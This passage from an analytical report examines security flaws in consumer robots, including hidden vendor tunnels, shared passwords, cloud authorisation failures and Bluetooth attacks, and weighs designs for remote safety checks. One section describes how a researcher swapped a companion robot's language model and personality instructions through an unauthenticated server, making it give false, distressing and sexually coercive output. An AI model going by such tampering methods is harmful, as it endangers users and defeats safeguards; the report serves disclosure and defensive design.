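Part of this disagreement may come from different accounts of what an attacker needed. Axios describes the robots' locations and cameras as open to anyone who found a public web interface, whereas AHA! and SecurityWeek both report that an attacker needed the key. The medium score reflects the difficulty of getting that key. It also measures only the effects on a computer system's secrecy, accuracy and availability, so a robot that can knock someone over gets the same score as an office server with the same flaw.

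In its reply, quoted by Axios, Unitree said hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" of an outside tunnel service and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. The company had since shut the service down. It said its newer models had a more secure version and weren't affected, and it called such tunnels a "common feature among many robots on the market".

Even if Unitree is right about how the researchers got the key, its statement confirms that a single stolen key let strangers alter programs on its customers' robots. The statement also doesn't address the main complaint, that Unitree hadn't told owners about the tunnel. Other manufacturers may well install such tunnels, but that doesn't help owners who don't know about them.

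Makris told Axios that he couldn't determine whether Unitree had intended to spy on customers or whether the tunnel was the result of "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, called it intentional. Some evidence suggests a less sinister explanation, that Unitree planned to sell remote access but never finished the product. The robots contained remains of an older tunnel program, and Unitree's website for the tunnel service had an unfinished payment page. This wouldn't explain why Unitree left the tunnel running on robots around the world without telling anyone.

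### Yarbo's self-restoring tunnel

Yarbo, a brand of the Shenzhen company Hanyang Tech, sells a robot on tank treads that mows lawns, clears snow or blows leaves, depending on the attachment. The mower costs about $5,000 and weighs about 200 pounds (90 kg). Makris published a report on its security on 7 May 2026, and *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes what happened when Hollister let Makris demonstrate the flaws.

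Yarbo had installed a root-access tunnel on each robot. The company didn't mention the tunnel in its documentation, and the robot's settings had no switch for it. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), the tunnel survived a factory reset and ordinary software updates, and the robot routinely restored it at startup.

Yarbo also gave the whole fleet the same root password and stored it in the robots' software. Owners couldn't fix this by changing the password, because each software update restored the original. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), a Spanish government agency's record of the password flaw, rates it 9.8 out of 10, or critical. The tunnel has a separate rating of 7.2, which is lower because an attacker needs privileged credentials to exploit it. That rating understates the danger, since the shared password provided those credentials for every robot.

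The system that carries messages between robots, phone apps and Yarbo's servers also had a weakness. Yarbo hadn't properly restricted who could send commands to which robot, so access to one robot gave access to the others. Makris could see the robots' locations and retrieve their owners' email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords.

Makris showed Hollister a robot mowing a field in upstate New York, interrupted it and steered its camera with an on-screen joystick. Later, with permission from an owner in California, he took control of a second mower from nearly 6,000 miles away. Hollister lay down in its path. The blades were off and the mower was in reverse, so the treads would reach him first. It climbed onto his chest before Makris backed it away.

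In a test described in Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026), nothing on board stopped a remote driver from backing the mower into a person. The paper concludes that the robot has no built-in safety feature that reacts to an obstacle. One test in reverse is too little to establish that, because the mower might have sensors that work only when it drives forward or mows by itself.

The mower has a red emergency stop button, but Makris says that after someone presses it, an attacker can send a command that unlocks the mower and restarts it. Hollister reports this as Makris's claim and doesn't describe testing it. If he is right, a person beside the mower can't be sure it will stay still. A safer design would have the button cut power to the motors directly and require someone at the machine to release it, so that no message from a server could undo the stop.

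### How many robots, and who has confirmed it?

Published counts of the affected robots range from about 6,000 to more than 11,000. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open home network* cites Makris's report for a figure of roughly 6,000, and Kaspersky writes that he was tracking 6,000 mowers when he published it. Hollister reports more than 11,000 worldwide and says a map showed around 5,400 of them in the United States and Europe. Sims, in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*, also reports about 11,000, including roughly 5,000 in the United States.

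None of these accounts explains the difference. The smaller number could be an earlier count, the number of robots online at one time, or a rounded version of the figure for the United States and Europe. The better estimate of the worldwide total is 11,000, because Hollister distinguishes it from the regional figure. All the counts come from Makris, and Yarbo hasn't published its own.

The flaws themselves have more independent support. Hollister drove to a house where Makris had located a mower, saw the machine from the pavement and found Wi-Fi networks with the names Makris had given him. Two owners confirmed that the passwords Makris had retrieved were theirs. One of them, the retired network architect Matt Petach, had put his mower on a separate guest network, so the retrieved password didn't give access to the rest of his home network.

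Yarbo has also conceded that the "core technical findings are accurate", in a response written by its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann (Yarbo (2026)). The entries in official databases add less evidence than they seem to. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) includes a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that a working demonstration exists and that the technical impact is "total", but the note classifies the reported flaw and doesn't describe a test by the agency.

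There is no public evidence in either the Go1 or the Yarbo case that criminals used the tunnel, or that the vendor used it to harm a customer. Makris and Finisterre wrote of the Go1 that this "does not matter", because installing the service without telling the user was bad practice in itself. It matters somewhat more when judging a safety tether, because the two cases show what a tunnel made possible but provide little evidence of how often anyone exploits one.

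### Yarbo's case for keeping a way in

Makris had contacted Yarbo on 12 April, more than three weeks before he published. Customer support described the tunnel as a safe feature that engineers used only to diagnose customers' problems, and the company assured him that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control". Security researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, but Makris decided that Yarbo wouldn't take this one seriously without publicity. In 2025, Unitree had stopped answering him and Finisterre about a flaw in its robots' Bluetooth set-up, according to IEEE Spectrum.

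Within a day, on 8 May, Yarbo announced that it had temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the root passwords. It still planned to let authorised staff connect remotely with the user's permission, and to gradually introduce a record of each login, as Hollister reported in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* (2026).

When Hollister asked why owners couldn't decide whether to have a tunnel at all, two Yarbo spokespeople replied that removing it would make it harder to resolve "safety, connectivity, and service issues quickly" when nobody could easily inspect the robot in person. This is a reasonable argument for remote repair, because a fault in a machine with blades can injure someone, and an engineer who can log in may find it sooner than one who has to wait for the mower to be shipped. But the engineer needs access only while there is a fault to examine, and Yarbo's tunnel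 was there all the time.

By 11 May, Yarbo had accepted this. Kohlmann told Hollister that there should be no remote backdoor "unless the user decides to opt-in". The robot would keep a set-up program that installed a temporary, single-use tunnel only when the owner started it. He warned that removing the old tunnel would take time (Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*).

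Yarbo has since published two progress updates. In the first, Yarbo (2026) reports that it has retired the old root passwords, cancelled the shared tunnel credentials and disabled the tunnel's connections on its servers. It also removed fixed credentials from its phone app and unnecessary reporting programs from the robots. In the second, it says that each robot now has its own credentials for exchanging messages with the servers, and that users can send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use.

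These changes would close the routes that Makris described, if they work as Yarbo claims. But Yarbo doesn't mention the opt-in design in either update, or say that it has removed the tunnel program from its robots. It still says in the later update that the "key security improvements" are complete. On 2 July 2026, Kaspersky wrote that it still wasn't clear whether Yarbo had fixed every flaw.

Owners will find it hard to check for themselves whether the tunnel has gone. Kohlmann said that every robot would soon have a unique root password, which Yarbo wouldn't give to the owner. Unique passwords protect the fleet much better than one shared password, but withholding them prevents owners from looking inside their own machines. Hollister suggests that Makris may be able to verify the changes.

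### A vacuum cleaner that stopped after its owner blocked it

A vendor can also use a remote channel against the robot's owner. The best-known report of this involves a $300 robot vacuum, the iLife A11. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, an engineer named Harishankar noticed that the vacuum was constantly sending logs and telemetry to its manufacturer. He hadn't agreed to that, so he blocked the servers that received the data but left the update servers reachable.

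The vacuum worked for a while, then refused to start. Technicians at a service centre switched it on and found nothing wrong. It ran for a few days after he got it back, then failed again. This happened several times, until the centre turned it away because it was out of warranty.

Harishankar took the vacuum apart and found that he could get root access without a password. He found a command in its logs, recorded at the moment the vacuum stopped working. He reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, and it worked. He now runs it without the manufacturer's servers. Tom's Hardware suggests that during the earlier repairs, technicians reset the software, which removed the command, and then tested the vacuum on a network that blocked nothing.

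The story depends on Harishankar's own account, and the article includes no response from iLife. The log entry and the successful repair are good evidence that a command disabled the vacuum, but it is less clear who or what issued it. Harishankar left open whether it was a deliberate punishment or an automatic response to the missing data. A program on the vacuum that reacted to losing its server might conceivably have left a similar entry.

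One reader of the article suggested that a manufacturer might want such a shutdown for safety, since it may be liable for injuries and might not want its robots to run without monitoring whether they are working safely. Another reader objected that a vacuum could do this monitoring on board. If iLife had such a reason, it hadn't told its customer or, apparently, the technicians who kept returning the vacuum to him.

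When Tesla removed FSD from cars with unauthorised devices, it told the owners why, and they could still drive their cars. Harishankar received no explanation and could not use his machine at all. He got around the shutdown before long, because the manufacturer had withheld only the permission to run, and all the programs needed for cleaning were on the machine itself.

### What separates a safety tether from a backdoor?

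If the vendor of the stove-clearing robot wanted to stop owners from deleting its plan checker, it could have the robot restore the checker at every start, undo any password changes and keep open a connection that the owner can't switch off. Yarbo's mowers did all of this for a diagnostic tunnel. Kohlmann said Yarbo had designed the program that replaced deleted files to protect important files from accidental deletion or damage. Such a program would also be a sensible way to protect a safety check.

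A tunnel that the owner can't remove therefore has the property that a safety tether needs. The two have to differ in what the vendor tells the owner, what the connection allows, who can see it being used and whether the owner agreed to it.

| | Unitree Go1 | Yarbo before the fixes | iLife A11, by its owner's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the vendor disclose the channel? | No | Not in the documentation | It didn't disclose the shutdown command |
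| What could someone do through it? | Watch the cameras; take full control if the password was unchanged | Take full control | Disable the robot |
| Could the owner see when someone used it? | No report of any such record | Yarbo promised an access history only afterwards | Only by taking the robot apart and reading its logs |
| Did the owner agree to it? | No | No | No |
| Could the owner remove it? | Yes, with some skill | Not through the settings, and updates restored it | Yes, after taking the robot apart |

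Limiting what people could do through Yarbo's tunnel would have made the most difference to safety. A server only needs to approve or refuse plans to enforce a plan check, but the tunnel let whoever logged in drive the robot, open its cameras at will, read the Wi-Fi password and install programs. If the robot had accepted only "approve" and "refuse" messages, an intruder could still have approved a dangerous plan or kept the robot from working, but couldn't have steered it into someone.

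Disclosure is easy for a vendor and doesn't weaken a safety check. A hidden check might catch a few owners who would have avoided it had they known, but the iLife case suggests that a capable owner eventually finds it. Secrecy also deprives honest owners of the chance to protect themselves. Petach put his mower on a separate network because he assumed that any such device might be hostile, but most buyers don't make that assumption.

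A record of each use of the tunnel would help settle disputes, but the vendor and the owner would both need a copy so that neither could rewrite it alone. The owner would have to trust a record held only by the vendor, and an owner with root access could alter one kept only on the robot. Yarbo has promised that its record will include who logged in, when and why.

Consent is harder to reconcile with enforcement. Yarbo's opt-in design suits repairs because an owner with a broken mower wants the help. It wouldn't work for a safety check meant to restrain the owner, since anyone planning to misuse the robot would decline. For such a check, the owner would have to agree when buying the robot and be unable to withdraw later. The vendor would therefore have to explain before the sale what the connection can do and under what conditions the company may stop the robot.

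Making the tunnel permanent was also less effective against determined owners than against ordinary ones. AHA! advised Yarbo owners to block the tunnel in their network's firewall, which requires no change to the robot. An owner with root access could probably also have removed the program that restored the files, although no published test confirms this. A stranger with the shared password could still log in to the mower of an owner who had changed nothing.

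A vendor that wants to stop capable owners from bypassing the cloud tether has to restrict access to the robot more tightly, as Yarbo is doing with unique passwords. This also makes it harder for owners to verify what the vendor has kept on the robot. An independent inspector would then need access to both the robot and the server, because an inspector can't tell from the robot alone who has the credentials.

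## How does a hijacked server compare with a hijacked robot?

If a fleet's safety checks run on the vendor's server, an intruder who takes over that server can disable them for every robot that depends on it.

### Why equal averages can hide different risks

Suppose a vendor has sold 10,000 stove-clearing robots with local plan checkers, and 1% of the owners remove the checker, leaving 100 robots unchecked. Now suppose the vendor runs the check on its server instead, and an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking over the server, which would leave all 10,000 robots unchecked. The expected number of unchecked robots is again 100. Both percentages are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

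The second average combines about 99 years out of 100 in which no robot loses its check with one year in which all 10,000 do, so no single year matches it.

| | Owners remove local checks | An intruder takes over the server |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of unchecked robots | 100 | 100 |
| Number in an ordinary year | About 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Number in the worst year of a hundred | About 125 | 10,000 |

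Over ten years, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

The difference matters if harm grows faster than the number of robots. If 100 owners misuse their robots at different times of the year, police and fire services face about two incidents a week and can deal with them one at a time, but they couldn't deal with 10,000 on the same evening. An attacker also has reason to put much more effort into hijacking a whole fleet than one household's robot.

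Some of the example's assumptions favour the local check. It assumes that owners act independently, but the trade in drone modifications showed that one capable seller can supply thousands of people, so the 1% could become 30% within months. It also counts robots by the year, which leaves out how long each one is affected. An owner who removes a check usually leaves it off, so 100 unchecked robots add up to 36,500 robot-days a year. If the vendor regains its server after three days, a takeover accounts for 30,000 robot-days, which at a 1% chance per year averages 300 robot-days a year.

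Other assumptions in the example favour the server. One is that the tether stops every owner, but a tether that only withholds permission won't do that. If half of the 100 owners bypass it anyway, the expected number of unchecked robots rises to about 150, because the tether adds the risk of a takeover to the remaining risk from owners.

The example also treats every unchecked robot as equally dangerous. If the server only approves plans, an intruder could make it approve everything, but nearly all the robots would keep clearing stoves because their own planners would still propose ordinary plans. If the planner also runs on the server, the intruder can send all 10,000 robots a harmful plan.

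### A toy robot whose model a stranger could replace

In October 2026, reports described a robot with the second kind of server, the Eiliko, a palm-sized companion robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. Sammy Azdoufal, a security researcher, had examined it. According to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, the robot sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing, where Alibaba's language model Qwen composes a reply. The servers turn the reply into synthetic speech and send it back.

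The cloud flaws seem to concern mainly the Eiliko, although Cybernews extends the findings to an older model, the Eilik. According to the company's feature list, cited in Gulf News' *Why desktop robots are learning to show personality*, the Eilik doesn't support AI or voice interaction, and its basic functions work without Wi-Fi.

Some of Energize Lab's servers didn't require a login. Azdoufal could switch a robot to a model of his choice, replace its voice and rewrite the instructions that governed its personality. He says owners would have had no indication of the change.

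TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a test for The Verge in which Azdoufal remotely altered a reporter's robot. The robot then told the reporter that his parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat. Some safeguards still worked, as the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car and avoided the question of whether vaccines cause autism. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

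So whoever controlled the server could change or disable the robot's safeguards. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once, but none of the reports describes anyone trying it.

An Eiliko weighs about 230 grams, so it can do little physical harm. If the stove-clearing robot's planner ran on a server with the same flaw, an intruder could replace both the planner and any plan checker running beside it.

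### How many robots, and what did the company do?

The published robot counts differ mostly because they measure different things. According to internal company data that Azdoufal obtained, Energize Lab had made about 171,000 robots. Owners had registered roughly 74,500 of them, and between 61,500 and 68,000 had connected to the cloud within the past year. TechSpot's figure of 68,000 matches the top of that range. Azdoufal also found 103,956 household internet addresses for the Eiliko line alone, more than the number of registered robots. Many internet providers change customers' addresses from time to time, so some households probably appear more than once.

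Cybernews reports about 8.3 million conversations, stored as readable text in one Alibaba database, while TechSpot gives The Verge's figure of 13 million. Neither explains the difference, but the larger number might include other databases or come from a later count. Even the smaller number averages more than 120 conversations per active robot.

Energize Lab was slow to respond. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* reports that The Verge spent over a month trying to reach the company through ten email addresses and LinkedIn, and received only an automatic message and a vague promise to inform the technical team. Azdoufal had given the company 72 hours, but long after that deadline, 42 of the 44 flaws he could check remotely were still open. Nine of the flaws entered the public CVE catalogue on 15 October. Four of them were rated critical, including one that let a stranger change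 the robot's model without logging in.

The company has since apologised, according to TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike*, a Turkish report. The company said it had closed outside access, disabled the interface that let people change the robot's answers, and suspended the robot's long-term memory. The report mentions no independent test of these claims.

Azdoufal may not have been the first intruder. Cybernews reports that hackers had already compromised an Energize Lab server in March 2026, through a Pakistani college's website on the same server. Azdoufal found no evidence that they had altered the robots' software, but judged that they were "one permission check away" from being able to do so.

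### Vacuum cleaners that shared a server

Azdoufal had accidentally found a similar fault in February 2026 while trying to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The credentials for his own vacuum also worked for others, and the servers treated him as the owner of them all (Fortune, 2026). Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he could access live camera pictures, microphone sound, maps and status data from nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

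Shark's robot vacuums had the same kind of fault on a much larger scale. Each vacuum used a digital certificate to identify itself to a cloud service that its maker, SharkNinja, rented from Amazon. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificate from one vacuum let him send commands to others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the commands ran with full administrative rights and exposed live camera images, stored maps and Wi-Fi passwords.

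He tested this only on vacuums he had bought. To estimate the size of the fleet, he watched one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of those vacuums, 673,816 (44%) replied to a test message. A reply shows that a vacuum was online and listening for commands. It doesn't show that he could have taken it over, though the flaw gave little reason to expect that most of them were protected.

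In Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State called the Shark flaw an "authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication establishes who is sending a message, and authorisation determines what that sender may do. Shark's cloud service identified each vacuum correctly but let it command the others. DJI described its own flaw as a problem with validating permissions, which suggests much the same mistake.

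An owner with root access is more dangerous to other people if the server fails to limit what a robot's credentials permit. The owner can read the credentials stored on the robot and use them to access the fleet. A fully local robot with no shared service holds no such credentials, so its owner can misuse only that robot.

A vendor can limit the damage by dividing its fleet. Shark's certificates, for example, worked only in their own cloud region. If the vendor of the 10,000 stove-clearing robots used ten separate servers for 1,000 robots each, and each server had a 1% yearly chance of being hijacked, the expected number of unchecked robots would still be 100, but one takeover would affect only 1,000. This works against a stolen password but less well against a design fault that all ten servers share, because an intruder who has defeated one server can repeat the attack on the rest.

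### Robots that a stranger nearby can take over

Keeping a robot's models and checks on board doesn't protect them from every attacker. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre, who had found the Unitree Go1's tunnel, disclosed a flaw called UniPwn. It affected the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a Unitree robot on their Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as vulnerable, and NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official US record, attributes the flaw to their shared firmware.

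Unitree had given all these robots the same encryption keys, which had become public, and the robots didn't properly check the Wi-Fi settings they received. As a result, a stranger within Bluetooth range could gain root access and delete a local safety check, just as the owner could. Keeping the robot off the internet wouldn't have stopped the attack, because it didn't go through a vendor's server.

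A second Bluetooth attack, UniBLEed, did involve Unitree's cloud service. Olivier Laflamme published it in August 2026, after about three months of work on the G1. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of the secret key that protected its Bluetooth settings. Only Unitree's servers could decrypt the key, but they did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Flaws in the robot's own software then let an attacker with the key gain root access.

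The vendor's server thus supplied an essential part of an attack on a robot in the same room. Going by that description, the robot didn't need to be online, because the attacker's device contacted the server. An owner who had disconnected a G1 to avoid the risks of Unitree's cloud would apparently still have been exposed to this attack.

Laflamme warned that an attacker could disable the G1's collision detection and other safety checks. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so a collision with a child could cause serious injury. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) also describes a separate way he found to gain root access, which started from the robot's local network and didn't use Bluetooth.

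Other robots have had local flaws. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi watch its camera feeds and steer it without a login, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Spain's cyber security agency knew of no fix.

A Bluetooth attacker, however, has to be close to the robot. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) reports that Makris drove Yarbo mowers in the United States from Germany. Both kinds of attack have been reported on Unitree's G1. In a conference abstract published by the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao say that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. UniPwn and UniBLEed, which work over Bluetooth, gave access only to robots within radio range.

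Both Bluetooth attacks could in principle spread from one robot to the next. That would make 10,000 local robots less independent than the calculation assumes, since they might all run the same faulty software. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. An infection might spread through a warehouse full of robots, but it would have trouble spreading across a town where robots were several streets apart, unless someone moved an infected one.

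### How quickly can a vendor repair its robots?

The best reason to keep robots connected is that a vendor can patch the whole fleet without waiting for owners to act. Suppose all 10,000 stove-clearing robots have a flaw like UniPwn. If the vendor patches connected robots within a week, the fleet is vulnerable for at most 70,000 robot-days. Suppose instead that the robots are offline, half the owners install the patch by hand after 30 days, and the others never do. After a year, the total exposure is 1,975,000 robot-days, about 28 times as many.

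Actual repairs have taken anything from days to months.

| Flaw | Location of the fault | Speed of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Server | Within weeks, with patches on 8 and 10 February 2026 |
| Shark vacuums | Server | 141 days after the private report, 7 days after publication |
| UniBLEed: missing ownership check | Server | About two months after the report |
| UniBLEed: Bluetooth faults | Robot | New firmware on 1 September 2026, some weeks after the server repair |
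| UniPwn | Robot | About four months after the first contact, Unitree said most fixes were complete but had yet to deliver them |
| Eiliko | Server and robot | Unclear; the company says it has closed outside access |

The Shark case shows that a vendor can repair a server quickly but may put it off for months. SharkNinja only had to narrow the permissions in its own cloud account, and owners didn't have to install anything. Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March and later promised a repair by 10 July, but missed that date. Tokay0 made the flaw public on 13 July, according to CyberInsider, and the repair followed a week later, on 20 July. Most of the earlier delay was probably because the company hadn't made the repair a priority.

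A vendor may also announce a fix too early. DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the Romo flaw the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him, as Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* recounts. After DJI's patches, he said other flaws remained, including one that bypassed the camera's PIN.

These quick server repairs are weaker evidence for a tether than they seem, since the Romo and Shark flaws existed only because the vacuums depended on shared servers. Flaws in a robot's own software are a better test, and the record there is worse. Unitree took months to address UniPwn, even though many of the affected robots could receive updates online.

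UniBLEed is a stronger example for the vendor's side. Unitree added the missing ownership check to its server, which closed this route to other people's robots, including any that were offline. Paganini reports that Laflamme found working with Unitree close to ideal and that the company paid him $5,000. The server repair didn't remove the Bluetooth faults, so an attacker who already had a robot's key could presumably still have used it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree's firmware of 1 September blocks the whole attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it. An owner who keeps a G1 offline would have to find out about the new firmware and install it.

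Many robot flaws may never be fixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched in December 2026. Of its 255 records of robot flaws, only 127, or 49.8%, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some vendors may have repaired flaws without saying so, which would make the true share higher. The figures don't separate connected robots from offline ones, so they can't show how much a connection helps get flaws fixed.

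Older machines may stay vulnerable after newer ones are fixed, as a case from outside robotics suggests. Two researchers found that strangers could operate Elecbrakes trailer brakes over Bluetooth, and told the manufacturer in May 2026. It had updates for its current models by July, but owners of a discontinued model were still waiting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vulnerability could let hacker hijack electric trailer braking system remotely via Bluetooth*. Robots face the same problem when their support ends. In *Product Security*, Enabot promises UK buyers of its home robots support until a date between June 2028 and December 2030, depending on the model. After that, a connected robot may get no more fixes, though its connection may still give an intruder a way in.

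An attacker can use the system that delivers repairs to robots to install malicious software on them. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that some Ecovacs vacuums downloaded software without checking that it was intact, so an attacker could send them malicious updates. Clubic reports that Energize Lab's robots also downloaded updates without verification. An intruder who reached such an update system could do more lasting damage than one who only made a server approve bad plans, because the malicious software would stay on the robots after the vendor had regained control of its server.

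The vendor might not be able to remove malware from a hijacked robot remotely. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker who used UniPwn could block a robot's firmware updates without the owner noticing. Someone would then have to repair each robot by hand, even if the robots were still connected.

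## Can the checks be divided between robot and server?

An owner with root access can delete a check that runs on the robot, and an intruder who takes over a server can disable one that runs there. But the checks don't all have to run in one place. Google DeepMind, for instance, advises developers to combine its local VLA with a separate reasoning model, low-level controllers and hardware safety mechanisms.

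The five designs below divide the work differently, and a vendor could combine several of them in one robot.

### Physical limits on the robot, judgement on the server

In this design, the stove-clearing robot's own computer always enforces limits on speed, force and clearance, and no message from the server can relax them. The robot sends each plan the planner drafts, along with a map of the kitchen, to the server, where a large model checks whether the plan makes sense in that room, for example whether a bowl would melt on the burner. If no answer arrives in time, the robot keeps to a short list of tasks that don't need this check, such as putting down what it is holding and returning to its dock.

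*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system with a similar division. A VLA and other programs propose up to 16 short movements. A learned model predicts how far each one would advance the task and how likely it is to cause a collision, then ranks them. A separate program, the shield, rejects every movement that breaks a fixed limit for that robot, such as its braking distance. The learned model can change which permitted movement the robot makes, but it can't override a rejection. If the shield rejects all the movements, the robot brakes. It can then back up, look for other movements or call a human operator.

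They ran 600 simulated attempts with each set-up.

| Set-up | Successful attempts | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking or shield | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% |

The shield prevented most of the collisions, while the ranking mainly helped the robot finish its tasks. The three-point difference in success between the last two rows could be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge.

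In tests on real hardware, a typical decision took 590 ms on the robot's computer and 165 ms with a desktop graphics card on the local network. The shield took 14 ms either way, because it always ran on the robot. In 0.4% of decisions, the remote answer missed a 300 ms deadline and the robot fell back on its own computer. At one decision every 165 ms, that is about once every 40 seconds. These tests used a fast local network, and a robot that depends on the internet would probably need its fallback more often.

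All three researchers work for a robotics company. Their remote model predicted collisions and failures but did not predict whether a bowl would melt. The simulation still supports keeping physical limits on board, because without the ranking this robot would complete fewer tasks but have hardly any more collisions.

A program separate from the model must enforce the limits. Kim and colleagues point out that if safety depends only on a model's training, nothing outside the model can stop an unsafe action when that training fails.

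The server's contribution can also be made less sensitive to delay. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, the server sends guidance about the task instead of finished movements, and the robot combines it with its current camera image. This guidance goes out of date more slowly than a list of movements, but a long disconnection can still make it useless, so the paper also recommends a local fallback.

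The robot can make some decisions without consulting the server. *Risk-Adaptive Edge--Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car that reacts cautiously on its own and queries the cloud only when certain events occur. A household robot could likewise send pictures only when it needs help, although an owner with root access could stop it from sending any.

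### Signed rules that the robot stores

A vendor can sign a file of safety rules with a secret key, just as a server can sign approvals. The robot verifies the file with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. The system would work like this:

1. The vendor writes the rules, gives them a version number and signs the file.
2. The robot downloads the file, verifies the signature and confirms that the version is newer than the one it has.
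3. The robot stores the rules and checks every plan against them, online or offline.
4. When the vendor finds a gap in the rules, it publishes a new version, which each robot downloads the next time it connects.

The version number stops anyone from reinstalling older, more permissive rules, but only if the robot has a reliable record of the latest version it has accepted. *AuthGuard-R*, which signs permissions for single tasks, has the same problem. If someone restores the robot's storage to an earlier state, an expired permission can become valid again. The paper suggests a counter that can only go up, or a trusted record kept elsewhere.

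RoboGuard's two stages could also be divided between server and robot, although Ravichandran and colleagues don't propose this. The language model that writes the formulas could run on the server, and the automaton that enforces them, which needs little computing power, could run on the robot. The server would sign a formula such as G(holding(pan) → ¬goto(nursery)), and the robot would obey it even during an outage.

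Stored formulas can become outdated because they depend on the map. In one test with a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraints until the robot found a person. An offline robot that relied on stored formulas would have missed the new constraint. The vendor can reduce the problem by writing general rules, such as keeping hot objects at least a metre from any person, but then the robot has to recognise people and hot objects by itself.

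Signed rules limit what an intruder can do after taking over the server. Rules change rarely, so the vendor can keep the signing key on a computer with no internet connection. The intruder could then withhold new rules but couldn't loosen the existing ones. A server that approves plans all day needs its key online, where an intruder may be able to use it.

A signed rule can still be wrong. In an early trial of AuthGuard-R, the gate let a robot return to its base when it shouldn't have. The researchers had meant to allow this only when the battery was low, but had left that condition out of the signed mission.

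### How long should a lease last?

Engineers already use leases to coordinate servers. The paper *Bodega* (2025) defines a lease as a limited-time promise from one computer to another. The issuer can revoke the lease early, but if it can't reach the holder, it has to wait for the lease to expire.

The server would sign a lease that names the robot and an expiry time. The robot would request a new lease at regular intervals. If its lease ran out, it would put down what it was holding, park and refuse new tasks.

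Suppose each lease lasts L hours and the robot renews it every r hours. In the worst case, the connection fails just before a renewal. The last renewal was r hours ago, so L − r hours remain. The robot therefore keeps a valid lease through any outage of up to L − r hours, provided it renews as soon as the connection returns.

If the vendor bans an owner just after a renewal and the owner immediately disconnects the robot, the robot can keep working for the full L hours.

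| Lease (L) | Renewal interval (r) | Outage the robot always survives (L − r) | Longest time a banned owner can continue (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 week | 1 day | 6 days | 1 week |

During a 17.5-hour outage, a robot with the one-hour lease would stand idle for more than 16 hours, while one with the one-week lease wouldn't stop. If an attacker took the vendor's server offline for three days, all 10,000 robots with one-hour leases would stop within an hour. With one-week leases, the vendor would have time to restore the server before any robot stopped.

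No choice of L and r avoids this trade-off, because L − r is always less than L. A vendor that wants its robots to keep working through a day offline has to let a banned owner keep using one for more than a day.

Even under the one-hour lease, a robot could throw a hot pan at someone before the lease expires. A lease limits how long misuse can continue after the vendor finds out, but the vendor can't tell from the renewals what the robot is doing. Leases are more useful against slower problems, such as a stolen robot or a software version that turns out to be dangerous.

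A lease renewed every 10 minutes also reveals much more about the household than one renewed once a day. The robot contacts the vendor up to 144 times a day, which shows fairly precisely when its owner switches it on.

A lease also needs a clock that the owner can't slow down or turn back. Bodega assumes the clocks at both ends run at nearly the same speed, which is reasonable for a company's own servers but not for a robot whose owner wants the lease to last longer. *T-Lease* (2021) specifies a lease that should remain valid even when an attacker interferes.

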